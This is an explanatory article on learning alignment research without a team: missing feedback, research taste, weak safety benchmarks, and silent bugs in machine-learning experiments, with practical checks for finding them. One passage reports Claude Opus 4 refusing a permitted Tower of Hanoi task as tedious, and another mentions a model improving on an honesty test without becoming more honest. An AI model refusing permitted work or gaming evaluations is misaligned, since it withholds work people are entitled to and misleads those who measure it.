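# Learning alignment research alone: missing feedback, isolation and judging one's own work

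## What feedback does a person lose by learning alignment research alone?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its behavior line by line, so it can behave differently from how they wanted. Alignment researchers test models for dishonesty, look for its causes inside the model, and try training methods that might reduce it. Most work at AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes or universities.

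A solo learner builds alignment research skills without an employer, a supervisor or a mentored program (a fixed-term scheme that pairs selected applicants with experienced researchers). Some people choose this, for example because they want to live in a particular place or have commitments that rule out a full-time job (Hobbhahn, 2022, *Some advice on independent research*). Others do it after a rejection. Applications to MATS, the best-known mentored program, have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post from within Apollo Research when it was new, said such programs were turning away a lot of great people and called independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of them.

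A learner usually starts modestly. She might replicate a published study to see whether she gets the same result, run small experiments of a few days each on a freely available model that fits on rented hardware, or work through a self-paced course. ARENA is a widely used set of coding tutorials, and Hobbhahn pointed beginners to curricula by Jacob Hilton and Gabriel Mukobi.

### Research and upskilling

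Hobbhahn wrote his advice as a PhD student who had done about a year of independent research on the side. He thinks the most important question for anyone considering independent research is whether they want to do research or upskill. Research aims to add to what people know, while upskilling builds the person's own skills and knowledge and need not produce anything new. The two overlap, but he reports that people who asked him for advice about independent research often realized while talking to him that they mostly wanted to understand and replicate existing work.

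The distinction matters here because the two need different feedback. Someone who replicates a paper has an answer key of sorts: if the paper reports 92% and she gets 91%, she has probably done it right. Someone after a new finding has no such number. (The answer key is not perfect either. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, warns in *My research process* that many papers are flawed or outright false. So when the numbers disagree, the mistake could be hers or the paper's, and a beginner has little to go on in deciding which.)

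Jozdien, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, described attempting original work too soon. Jozdien learned a lot from finding out what was wrong with that work, but lacked the context to know what was new or which parts would be hard. Jozdien had expected to contribute something original early, so got discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

Hobbhahn notes that independent research is close to paradoxical. It requires an agenda, basic research skills, self-discipline, and some way to evaluate and correct one's own work. People who have all of these can often get hired, and those who don't probably won't produce good research alone. He thinks the paradox is only apparent, because upskilling for a job and moving between jobs are both good reasons to work independently for a while. But people who are still upskilling, almost by definition, can't yet evaluate and correct their own work.

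### The machine, the data and other people

It helps to separate three places that feedback can come from, and for that a few basic ideas from machine learning are necessary.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, step by step, to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. The loss is a single number for how far off the outputs still are, which training reduces. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output.

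Suppose a learner wants to know whether a language model internally represents the difference between true and false statements. She feeds it a thousand statements, half of them false, and records its internal activity. Then she trains a small classifier, called a probe, to sort the true statements from the false ones using only those recordings.

A person learning alone gets her first feedback from the computer, when she sees whether her program runs. If she has misspelled a variable, the program stops with an error message that points to the line. If it runs, she can watch the loss go down. This feedback costs almost nothing, arrives within seconds or minutes, and is as good for her as for someone at a large laboratory. But it is narrow, because a program can run to the end and still compute the wrong thing.

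She can learn from the data whether her result holds. If the probe sorts 90% of the statements correctly, she can compare that with a baseline, the simple method or untreated condition that a result has to beat. A rule that just looks for the word "not" might get 88%. The 90% might also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the probe's starting values and the order of the examples. If she changes the seed and the accuracy drops to 70%, the first figure was largely luck. She can run both checks by herself, but she has to think of them first.

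A person learning alone misses feedback on whether her work is correct, new and worth doing. Suppose she trains a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. Someone who has built similar datasets might notice that her false statements are longer on average, so the probe may be detecting length. Someone who knows the literature might tell her that three groups have already done this. Someone with experience might ask what anybody would do differently if the probe worked. Reading can partly replace the first two kinds of feedback, but more computing time can't replace the third.

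A person learning alone still gets all the feedback that comes from the machine. In principle she also gets all the feedback that comes from the data, but in practice I expect much of the harm from working alone to occur here, because on a team it is often a colleague who asks whether she tried another random seed.

 What she loses outright is the feedback from other people.

### What a team supplies without anyone asking

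In a research group, people get much of this feedback without having to arrange it. A colleague reads the code before anyone relies on its output. A supervisor asks for the evidence behind a claim, and asks again when it is weak. The supervisor may also push to drop a project that isn't making progress, a decision that Hobbhahn says a person working independently has to make herself. Group members learn what is normal by watching each other, such as how many seeds people run, which baselines they expect, how long competent people take to get a first result, and how often they fail. They also have each other's company, which affects whether they continue.

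People who work alone describe these gaps in similar terms. In early 2023, commenting on the post *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, one full-time alignment researcher wrote that being part of a group would make the work a lot more effective, and named two modest benefits, sharing the burden of routine code and having a reviewer to point out mistakes. Another, in London, had spent nine months purely on building skills and then a few months on independent research. They found this a great way to build some skills, but found research skills hard to build without feedback from more experienced people. Ideas took so long to play out that they struggled to know whether to stick with one or try another.

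A researcher at the nonprofit FAR AI went further in the same thread, doubting that most people can do well at independent research without supervision, because no other field has its junior people work this way. Someone replied that Einstein had his miracle year in roughly such conditions, and that independent work is probably easier in a field without settled methods than in a mature one. The second point has some merit, but Einstein's best year is weak evidence about most people, and the commenter conceded that most researchers working this way won't produce anything useful. These comments all come from a handful of people who chose to post, so they are better evidence of what is missing than of how much its absence matters.

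Feedback also varies between teams, and institutional feedback is not always about whether the work is correct. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that when people outside the research team commented on papers, they mostly discussed how the papers would look and said little about rigor or merit. A solo learner avoids that kind of feedback.

### Fast skills and slow skills

The losses do not fall evenly across the skills a researcher needs. A feedback loop is the cycle of acting, learning how well it went, and adjusting, and Nanda's main claim about learning research is that people improve fastest where this cycle is shortest. He orders the skills roughly like this:

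| Time until the verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; reading a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; recognizing a bad idea before spending a project on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

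The lower rows make up much of what researchers call research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. In *My research process*, Nanda compares acquiring it to training a neural network, but there is very little training data. Suppose a learner runs eight experiments a day and starts a new project every three months. In a working year of 250 days, she gets feedback on about 2,000 experiments but only four choices of project. The feedback on her project choices is also hard to interpret, because a project can fail through bad luck or bad execution as well as through a bad choice.

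A group helps most here, because in a group of eight people working at the same pace, she would see how thirty-two projects turned out. A mentor also helps, by giving judgments that Nanda describes as "supervised data", meaning training examples that come with the right answer. Learning from one's own projects is more like reinforcement learning, in which the learner acts for a long time, gets a score at the end, and has to work out which actions earned it. A mentor can tell her within the hour that an idea is weak and why, whereas alone she may need three months to discover that it is weak and may never discover why. Published papers also record how other people's ideas turned out, but Nanda calls them a biased dataset because researchers seldom publish failures.

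Even running an experiment, in the top row of the table, gives some feedback slowly. The learner gets a plot in ten minutes, but it can take her much longer to find out whether it means what she thinks it means. Nanda puts spotting subtle bugs in an experiment among the slower skills, and noticing that a result does not support the claim built on it is slower still.

Nanda bases his ordering on his own practice, which includes supervising more than twenty papers, not on a study that timed people as they learned. Still, it is hard to dispute that people learn more slowly when they get fewer verdicts, and the London researcher's complaint fits this well.

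### No agreed measure of success

Everything so far would apply to learning almost any kind of machine learning research alone. In alignment, there is also no agreed way to measure whether a piece of work made AI safer. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes, that it could be hard to know whether the field has succeeded in reducing the risk.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alignment research with capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), changes the training, and repeats. Alignment researchers mainly want to know whether a deployed model will take a harmful action, but nobody can safely put a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and count how often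 it does. So they measure proxies, for example by testing for honesty, studying weaker models, or looking for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about what a deployed model will do.

The proxies are unreliable. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, both in their technical quality and in what people can infer about safety from the scores. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision, and that tests often capture abstract concepts such as deception poorly.

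For a solo learner, the consequence is that other people matter more. Imagine two people working alone. One claims to have found a way to train a small model in half the time. She can post the code, and anyone with a suitable computer can time it. The other claims that his method makes a model less deceptive, and his evidence is a better score on an honesty test. Is the model more honest, or has it merely got better at this test? He can run more tests, but at some point the answer depends on judgment, and the people with practiced judgment are the ones he does not have. (Even they may get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on some of these questions human judgment is systematically flawed. Their main concern is AI agents that do alignment research, but they apply this point to human researchers too.)

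How much the missing feedback hurts depends on the project. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, while deciding what a paper implies is a fuzzy one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest, especially where experiments or formal methods can check it.

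Much of what beginners do has results that are easy to check. The learner with the probe can write it, train it, and compare its accuracy with a published figure without knowing whether probes reduce the risk from AI. She needs to know that once the probe works and she has to decide what to do next.

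## Why do bugs in machine learning experiments go unnoticed?

A published figure helps the learner with the probe only if her own figure means what she thinks it does. Her program may contain a silent bug, which produces plausible but wrong output without an error message. All software can have silent bugs, but machine learning code is especially prone to them.

Suppose a programmer writes a function to sort names and gets one comparison backwards. She sees at once that the names are in the wrong order, because she knows what a sorted list looks like. But the correct output of deep learning code is unknown, as Gwardys notes in *torchtest2* (2026), a paper about a tool for catching silent bugs. If a bug limits her classifier to 84% accuracy, she can't tell from the score that correct code would have reached 91%.

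Training also works around mistakes, because it lowers the loss as far as the code allows, even when the code is faulty. Karpathy (2019), in *A recipe for training neural networks*, gives the example of a programmer who adds mirror images to her training pictures but forgets to swap the labels "left" and "right" to match. The network can still do pretty well, because it can learn to detect the mirror images and flip its answers for them. He warns that a badly configured network will raise an error only if the programmer is lucky, and that most of the time it will train but work a bit worse.

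Gwardys's experiments suggest that a program running without crashing is weak evidence that it is correct. He planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 working models, which gave him 2,561 faulty versions. Checking that the model runs caught almost none of them, as expected, since he chose bugs that don't cause crashes. He also tried a popular check, which is to train the model repeatedly on one small batch of examples and see whether the loss falls. That caught only 22%. In the other cases, the faulty model learned the batch much as a working one would.

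### A language model that learns to copy

A bug can also make a result look too good. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. At each position, it uses the tokens so far to give every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Before training, it gives each about the same probability, so its loss starts near ln 50,257, or 10.8. A good model of that size ends up around 3, which is about the loss it would get by giving the right token a 5% chance every time.

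To train such a model, the programmer pairs each token with the one after it, by shifting the text one place. Suppose she forgets the shift and uses the same text as both input and target:

| The model has read | Correct target | Target without the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The | cat | The |
| The cat | sat | cat |
| The cat sat | on | sat |

In the right-hand column, the answer is always the token that the model has just read, so the model only has to copy it and doesn't need to learn anything about language. Residual connections make copying easy because they carry each layer's input forward and add to it. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) point out that these connections tie a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) to the current token, while normal training involves predicting the next one. Without the shift, this conflict disappears and the loss falls toward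 zero. If the model gives the current token a probability of 99.9%, the loss is 0.001.

Judging by the loss curve alone, the researcher appears to have trained an exceptionally good language model, but if she asks it to continue a sentence, it will repeat the last word over and over.

It's an easy mistake to make because libraries do the shift in different places. The model classes in the widely used Hugging Face library shift the targets themselves, as a forum answer in *Source and target vs input and labels for causal autoregressive language models* explains, so it is correct to give them the same text as both input and target. A programmer who writes her own training loop usually has to do the shift herself. In *Assignment of Course 3 week 2*, a question on an online course's forum, sachin_B_S noticed that the inputs and targets were identical and asked what stopped the model from learning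 to copy. The answer was that this model contained a layer that shifted its input.

A learner who moves code between these settings can therefore leave out the shift or do it twice. If she does it twice, the model trains to predict the token after next. That is harder, so the loss falls but settles higher than it should, and she may think the model is just weak.

### Mistakes typical of alignment experiments

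In many alignment experiments, the learner prompts a language model that is already trained and measures its answers or activations. Because she doesn't train the model, she doesn't even have a loss curve to look at, and some mistakes are particularly easy to make.

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These markers vary between model families. If the learner leaves them out or uses another family's, she still gets fluent answers, but her prompts don't match the format the model was trained on. Suppose she compares how often two models refuse harmful requests, and formats the prompts wrongly for one of them. She may find a difference of twenty percentage points and attribute it to safety training, when some or all of it comes from the formatting.

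Many models also expect a special token at the start of the text. Often the chat template adds it, and then the tokenizer adds it again. The model's answers may still look normal, but every later token has moved one place along, so code that reads the activations at, say, the tenth position reads those of a different token.

The learner can also read activations at the wrong position when she processes many statements together. To do this, she adds meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones until all are equally long. If the padding goes at the end and her code reads the last position, she gets the activations for padding in every statement except the longest ones. Her probe might still sort 75% of the statements correctly, because those activations can contain information about earlier tokens. She might then conclude that the model represents truth only weakly, and unless she is replicating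 a study, she has no published figure to compare with hers. Even at the right position, she has to consider which layer she is reading. Lys and colleagues looked for the point inside trained models where activations shift from reflecting the current token to reflecting the next one.

### Matthew Rahtz's replication

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early paper on a method later used to train chat models. A reinforcement learning program, called an agent, usually gets its rewards from something like the points in a game. In this paper, people instead watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and picked the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards.

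Matthew Rahtz set out to reproduce a deep reinforcement learning paper alone, as a side project, because he had seen people recommend replication as a way to improve machine learning skills. He described the project in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018).

He finished a basic version, but training didn't work, and it took him a couple of months to find out why. He had normalized the video frames (rescaled their values to a standard range) when training the agent but forgotten to do so when training the reward predictor. He had also normalized the rewards incorrectly. Even in hindsight he saw no obvious clue. The predictor's accuracy was fine, and it was a long time before he thought to look carefully at the rewards it predicted.

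He got a clue when the network worked much better on the difference between successive frames than on the frames themselves. He was tempted to keep the improvement and move on, but he couldn't see why the change should matter so much in such a simple environment. When he looked into it, he realized that subtracting one frame from another removes the background, which suggested a problem with normalization.

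While tidying up the code at the end, he found that he had also implemented dropout wrongly. Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step, which helps stop the network from memorizing its examples. The reward predictor ran the two clips through identical copies of the same network, so the same parts should have been off in both copies, but they weren't. When he fixed this, training broke completely, although the predictor's accuracy looked the same as before. Anyone judging the code by how well the agent learned would have thought the version with the bug was correct.

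For several months he missed another bug, this one in how the program ran several tasks at once. He had noticed the sign, a small drop in frames per second, but ignored it.

Then he couldn't train an agent on even his simplest task, moving a dot to the center of a square. He ran three more copies of the job that had worked, and the settings he had thought were fine succeeded only one time in three. This inconsistency makes bugs much harder to find, though it isn't strictly a bug itself. If correct code succeeds a third of the time, three runs in a row would fail about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) even after he had fixed the real problem.

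Rahtz had planned on three months, which he thought was pessimistic, and needed about eight. Some of the delay came from outside the project, but he also found that he spent his time debugging rather than writing code. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. A run could take ten hours, so testing a wrong guess could take all night. To his horror, he spent about $850 on rented computers, even though he could also use a university's machines for free.

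He felt that his engineering had improved a lot. His research ability, which he had been trying to build, hadn't improved much.

This is one person's project, and reinforcement learning is unusually unstable. A learner who trains a probe on a finished model gets results in minutes, and they depend less on luck, but she can just as easily forget to normalize something.

### What coding models have changed since

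Rahtz did this before language models could write useful code. Today a learner can get a first version of such a program from a coding model the same day. She can also give the model the whole program and ask what might be wrong. Normalizing the data in one place and forgetting to in another is a well-known mistake, so the model would have a good chance of pointing it out, and what took Rahtz two months might take an afternoon.

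But writing the first version was the smaller part of his work. A coding model doesn't change how often correct code fails by chance, and it can't check her result against the right answer, because nobody has it. It can also make some bugs harder to notice. Rahtz found his because details of a program he had written himself puzzled him, and someone who has only skimmed the code has fewer chances to notice such details. If she tells a coding model that training fails, it might well propose using the difference between frames, which would improve the results without fixing the bug.

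### Bugs in the learner's own code

The largest collection of bugs like Rahtz's comes from Hong, Sun and colleagues, in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*. PyTorch is a library of ready-made parts for building and training neural networks. The researchers gathered 14,523 posts marked as solved on its official forum, used a chatbot to discard most of the irrelevant ones, and read the rest themselves. They found 365 silent bugs in users' programs.

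| Where the mistake was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running the model | 196 | Forgetting to clear old gradients before the next step |
| The model and its settings | 90 | Setting the learning rate far too high or too low |
| The data | 59 | Forgetting to shuffle the dataset |
| Use of graphics processors | 20 | Moving data between processors needlessly |

The gradients in the top row are the directions in which training should adjust the model's numbers. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the old ones unless the program clears them, so a programmer who forgets to clear them trains the model on a sum that includes outdated gradients. Hong and colleagues point out that if she suspects the data and cleans it, the results may improve, and she will wrongly think she has found the cause.

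In another of their cases, a developer moved a model from Keras, another framework, to PyTorch and got lower accuracy. The two frameworks choose different starting values for one kind of layer, and he hadn't set them himself, so the models differed even though he had copied the design correctly. The same problem can arise in a replication.

These bugs don't only affect beginners, since some of the people asking about simple ones had more than a year of experience. The sample is skewed because it includes only problems that somebody noticed and posted about. In 116 of the 365 cases, the complaint was that training progressed strangely, for example because the loss didn't fall. People seldom post on a forum because their results are too good, so the sample probably contains too few bugs that make results look better than they are.

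Hong and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 192 pieces of code from these posts, 129 with a bug and 63 without. It found 51.9% of the bugs, and about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. The paper is from 2024, and learners can now use much stronger models.

Gwardys looked at where real silent bugs occur, using 28 PyTorch problems that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Thirteen raised an error message and six turned out not to be bugs. Of the nine silent bugs, only three were in the model itself. The other six were in the code around it, such as the part that loads the data or computes the score. Nine bugs is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because the code around the model is what people most often write themselves.

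Two of the nine would give misleading results in a probing experiment. One program shuffled the inputs and labels separately, so examples got other examples' labels. A probe trained this way would score about 50% on a balanced set of true and false statements, and the learner might report that the model has no internal representation of truth. Another program computed its accuracy on arrays of mismatched shape. If a learner compares a column of 100 predictions with a row of 100 labels, PyTorch may compare every prediction with every label, making 10,000 pairs. With equal numbers of true and false labels, the accuracy is then exactly 50%, however good the probe is.

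Mistakes in saving and scoring can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) describes one of each, made by someone training a GPT-2 model alone. His program was supposed to save a copy of the model's parameters whenever the loss went down, so that it could restore them once the loss rose. But the command he used returned a reference to the current parameters instead of a copy, so restoring them left the model unchanged. While fixing this, he noticed that he had been evaluating the model on only the first five batches of his test data.

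### Bugs in the tools

Sometimes the bug is in the framework rather than the learner's code. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most of its users work with. Three of them judged each report separately and then settled their disagreements. They kept only bugs that someone had reproduced and the developers had fixed, which left 77 silent bugs.

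The largest group of bugs, 30%, were wrong calculations. In one, Keras averaged the loss over batches without allowing for a smaller last batch. If a batch of two examples has an average loss of 10 and a batch of one has a loss of 9, the correct average is 9.67, but Keras reported 9.5. The error affected only the displayed loss. Another 13% involved saving and reloading. One user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it straight back, and got 50%. Some bugs were harmless, such as a progress bar that filled the screen with equals signs.

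Tambon and colleagues then surveyed 103 TensorFlow users, of whom 72.8% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that cause errors or freezes. The researchers had written to 4,187 addresses and posted on Reddit, so very few of the people they approached replied, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. For each type of bug, between 28% and 55% of respondents said they had encountered it. These figures may be underestimates because, as one respondent said, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway."

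Bugs in widely used tools can last for years. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to study old bug reports, find functions similar to the faulty ones, and write tests to check them for the same kind of mistake. They found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of them more than three years old. Existing automatic testers often run the same calculation on two kinds of processor and compare the answers, but this would have missed 96% of the bugs, mostly because both processors gave the same wrong answer. Most kinds of silent bug have no general test, because someone has to work out what each function should return.

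Compilers can also introduce bugs. PyTorch's compiler, which a learner can turn on with a single line, translates a model into faster code. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 2,542 reports and confirmed 116 bugs in which the compiled model silently gave wrong output. One model should have returned the numbers 2 to 7, but after compilation it returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. Such bugs made up 57 of the 296 PyTorch reports that the developers had marked as high priority over a year, almost as many as compiler crashes. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from training properly. Five existing testing tools together caught only a third of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark. The researchers' own tool, which has a language model alter existing tests, found 23 new bugs, and PyTorch's developers confirmed them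 all.

Professional teams miss these bugs too. During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, a fault in a training library made parts of the model fall out of sync across processors, and nobody noticed for ten days. *TTrace* (2025) reports 14 silent bugs, three of them new, in two libraries for training across many processors, though a solo learner will rarely use such libraries.

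None of these studies measured how often a wrong result comes from the tools rather than from the user's code. But a learner has good reason to suspect her own code first, because thousands of people run the common functions every day and nobody else has run her new script. Many of the tool bugs also appear only under unusual conditions. All 23 bugs that Li and colleagues traced to the compiler's final translation step involved extreme values or boundary cases. Gwardys checked published models and found three in the Hugging Face library (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) that don't apply the instruction to disregard padding, so padding changes their predictions. Few beginners will ever use these models.

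Interpretability work is more exposed to compiler bugs than most, because it often involves changing a model's computations while it runs. Li and colleagues found 18 bugs in how the compiler captures a model's operations, and half of them came from failing to trace users' own code. If a learner compiles a model and then edits its activations, a surprising result could come from the model, her edit or the compiler.

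## How can one person check an experiment without a code reviewer?

A learner can find many silent bugs by running her program on cases where she already knows roughly what should happen. In *A recipe for training neural networks*, Karpathy starts with the simplest version of an experiment, says what result he expects before each step, and adds nothing more until he has either seen that result or found out why it didn't occur. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

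A researcher working alone should first look at the raw data. Karpathy spends hours scanning examples before he writes any model code, and has found duplicates and corrupted labels that way. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025) describes a PhD student who was considering entering a research competition. She read some of the training data and found that much of it made no sense, and her supervisor agreed that the competition wasn't worth her time.

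### Checks on the training code

If an untrained model has *n* equally likely answers, its loss should start near ln *n*, which is 10.8 for GPT-2 and 0.69 for a true-or-false probe. If GPT-2 starts at 87, she has probably added up the loss over eight examples instead of averaging it. If it starts at 3, she has probably loaded a trained model by mistake. Checking the starting loss takes seconds, but it doesn't show whether she has the right targets. A model that guesses does equally badly on any target, so the loss still starts at 10.8 if she shifts the text twice.

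Next, she trains the model on one small batch, perhaps only two examples, until the loss is close to zero. If the loss won't go that low, something basic is wrong. The learning rate may be far off, or the code may not be updating the model. But passing this test is weak evidence, as Gwardys found, and it is even weaker for a probe. If she records 768 numbers for each statement, a linear probe can nearly always sort 50 statements perfectly, whatever labels she gives them.

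For a model that writes text, she can follow this with about a thousand examples of varied length, which also test her padding. Once the model has memorized them, she gives it the beginning of each and has it generate the rest. This also tests the code that generates text, because the model now has to continue from its own output, whereas during training it was always given the correct previous tokens. If the answers all break off at the same length, she forgot to raise a limit on output length.

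Then she removes the information the model is supposed to use. With the probe, she shuffles all the labels, trains again, and tests it on statements it wasn't trained on. If half the labels are "true", the accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 70%, she may be testing the probe on its own training examples, or the label may be part of the input. She can also set the inputs to zero, as Karpathy does. If the model does just as well without them, it wasn't using them.

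With a language model, she can train on sequences of random tokens. No model can predict these, so the loss on new sequences can't go below 10.8, except slightly by chance. If she has forgotten to shift the targets by one token, the loss will fall toward zero.

Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal flaws in the data. If her false statements are longer than her true ones, shuffling also breaks the link between length and label. The accuracy therefore falls to 50%, as it should, and she still doesn't know that her probe was detecting length.

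### Reading what goes in and what comes out

Karpathy recommends looking at the data immediately before it enters the model, because a later step can introduce errors into data that looked right earlier in the program. For a language model, this means turning the tokens back into text with the special tokens visible, which makes it easy to spot a doubled start token or a chat format meant for another model.

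She should also read the model's answers before she trusts a score. *My most common advice for junior researchers* describes language models that score zero when asked to write out the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,023 moves. Claude Opus 4 refused, calling the task "extremely tedious and error prone", but its answer showed that it could implement the necessary algorithm. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model lacked this ability.

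The same post recommends knowing the basic numbers, such as how many tool calls an agent makes and how long a model's reasoning is. The writer has worked on research where the model's reasoning was switched off by accident. An average reasoning length of zero would reveal that mistake. Very good results are also worth checking. When a student showed the supervisor from the competition story a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, the supervisor said the model had probably seen the test data.

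Reading a few examples will often miss a rare fault. If 1% of the examples are damaged, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance. Karpathy therefore also sorts the examples by anything he can measure and reads the outliers, which he says almost always reveal bugs.

### Comparing with known answers

A researcher building on a paper should reproduce one of its numbers before she changes anything. This can reveal a serious mistake anywhere between the data and the score, but it won't show where the mistake is. It also misses mistakes that the paper made too, and those that barely change the number. Even a tiny difference in settings can affect the result. Raffin (2023), in *Practical Tips for Reliable RL*, compares two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm that differ only in a constant that prevents division by zero,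 which is 0.0000001 in one and 0.00001 in the other.

In reinforcement learning, she can start with tasks so small that the right answer is obvious. Andy Jones recommended this in a 2021 blog post on debugging and called the tasks probe environments (unrelated to the probes above). One might last a single step, offer a single action and always give a reward of 1. If the agent doesn't learn to expect that reward, the bug must be in the few parts of the program that the task uses. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* points readers to Jones's post, and the AgileRL library now includes ready-made probe environments. After these, Raffin moves from easy known tasks to hard ones. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* also recommends watching the agent act, since it may be exploiting a bug in the game, which the learning curve wouldn't show.

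When a researcher working alone gets a wrong number, she can run the same input through her code and a trusted implementation, with the same parameters, and compare the intermediate values. If they agree up to layer 4 and differ at layer 5, she can look for the bug there. Differences in the last decimal places are normal. If there is no trusted implementation, she can write a slow but obviously correct version with plain loops and use it to test the fast one. Karpathy and *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025) recommend this.

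Comparing single passes through a finished model misses bugs that occur only in training. Raffin lists one from Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library. It involved RMSProp, an optimizer (the routine that updates a model's parameters) that TensorFlow and PyTorch implement differently. To find such a bug, a researcher would also have to compare the parameters after a training step.

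Finally, she breaks one part on purpose and checks that the result changes. If she replaces the activations with random numbers, the probe's accuracy should fall to 50%. If she edits a model's activations to change its behavior, making the edit a hundred times stronger should make the model produce gibberish. If the text stays the same, the edit isn't reaching the model. If she uses a program to count refusals, she can test it on ten answers she has labeled herself.

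An unexpected lack of change is also worth investigating when she didn't break anything. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* reports an attempt to reproduce experiments from five papers, which found errors in all five. In one case, two systems had identical scores, which seemed unlikely and turned out to be caused by a bug in how the code prepared their outputs for scoring.

Karpathy has a more exact version of this check for code that processes many examples at once. He makes the loss depend only on the output for one example, then calculates the loss's gradient with respect to every input. Only that example's input should have a nonzero gradient. If others do, the code is mixing examples together, a bug he has met several times. A network with this bug usually still trains fairly well, because it learns to ignore the other examples.

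By breaking things, she finds parts that have no effect. She doesn't find parts that have an effect but the wrong one.

### From 75% to a padding token

Suppose a learner replicates a paper whose probe sorts 92% of statements correctly, and hers gets 75%. She could blame the paper, try other layers until one does better, or report that her model represents truth less clearly. Instead, she looks for the cause:

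| What she does | What she finds | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the starting loss | 0.69 | The loss calculation is probably right |
| Shuffles the labels | 50% on new statements | The 75% doesn't come from a leak |
| Reads 20 decoded statements with their labels | All correct | The labels probably match |
| Groups the errors by length | 88% correct for the longest statement in each batch, 73% for the others | Something depends on the batch |
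| Records each statement separately and retrains | 91% | The problem is in the batching |
| Prints the token at the position she reads | Usually padding | She has been reading the wrong position |

She works in batches of eight, so seven statements in each batch usually have padding at the end. One result at 88% and seven at 73% average 75%, which explains the strange figure.

She had already seen the padding when she read the decoded statements, but she ignored it because padding is supposed to be there. Breaking down the errors by length gave her the clue, because it shouldn't matter whether a statement is the longest in its batch. If she had moved to another layer and got 80%, she might have stopped there.

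### Predictions and logs

The paper gave this learner a number to expect. When she has no such number, she can write down her own guess before the run. If she expects between 80% and 90% and gets 75%, she has a reason to investigate a result that might have looked reasonable without a prediction.

Rahtz developed a similar habit during his replication. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, he recommends stopping for five minutes before a run to ask, "How surprised would I be if this run failed?" If the answer is "not very", he imagines that it has failed, fixes whatever possible causes come to mind, and asks again. He didn't catch everything this way, but he had fewer failures that seemed obvious afterwards.

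He also learned to follow up on small things that didn't make sense. He distinguishes confusion from other discomfort, such as knowing that some code is ugly, which can often wait. Someone working alone has to set her own limit on how long she spends on these checks. *My most common advice for junior researchers* stresses that a sanity check should be quick, and warns against sitting down for a five-minute check and still building a huge data pipeline three hours later.

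The longer a run takes, the more she should think before starting it. When a test takes ten seconds, trying the first idea is usually faster than reasoning about it. But when a test takes ten hours, she gets one answer a night, and checking eight possible causes one at a time may take seven nights. If she can find measurements that each rule out half of the remaining causes, she needs only three. Rahtz sometimes spent several days thinking without starting a run, and he calls the switch to working this way a key turnaround in his productivity. Many beginners can avoid the problem by choosing faster experiments. *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* recommends interpretability partly because a person can learn it alone with short feedback loops and modest computing power, and suggests starting with projects of one to five days.

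With slow runs, she also needs a log, because otherwise she will forget what she has tried. Rahtz kept his in four parts:

- the specific output he was working on
- his thoughts about the current problem and what to do next
- the runs in progress, with the question each was supposed to answer
- the results

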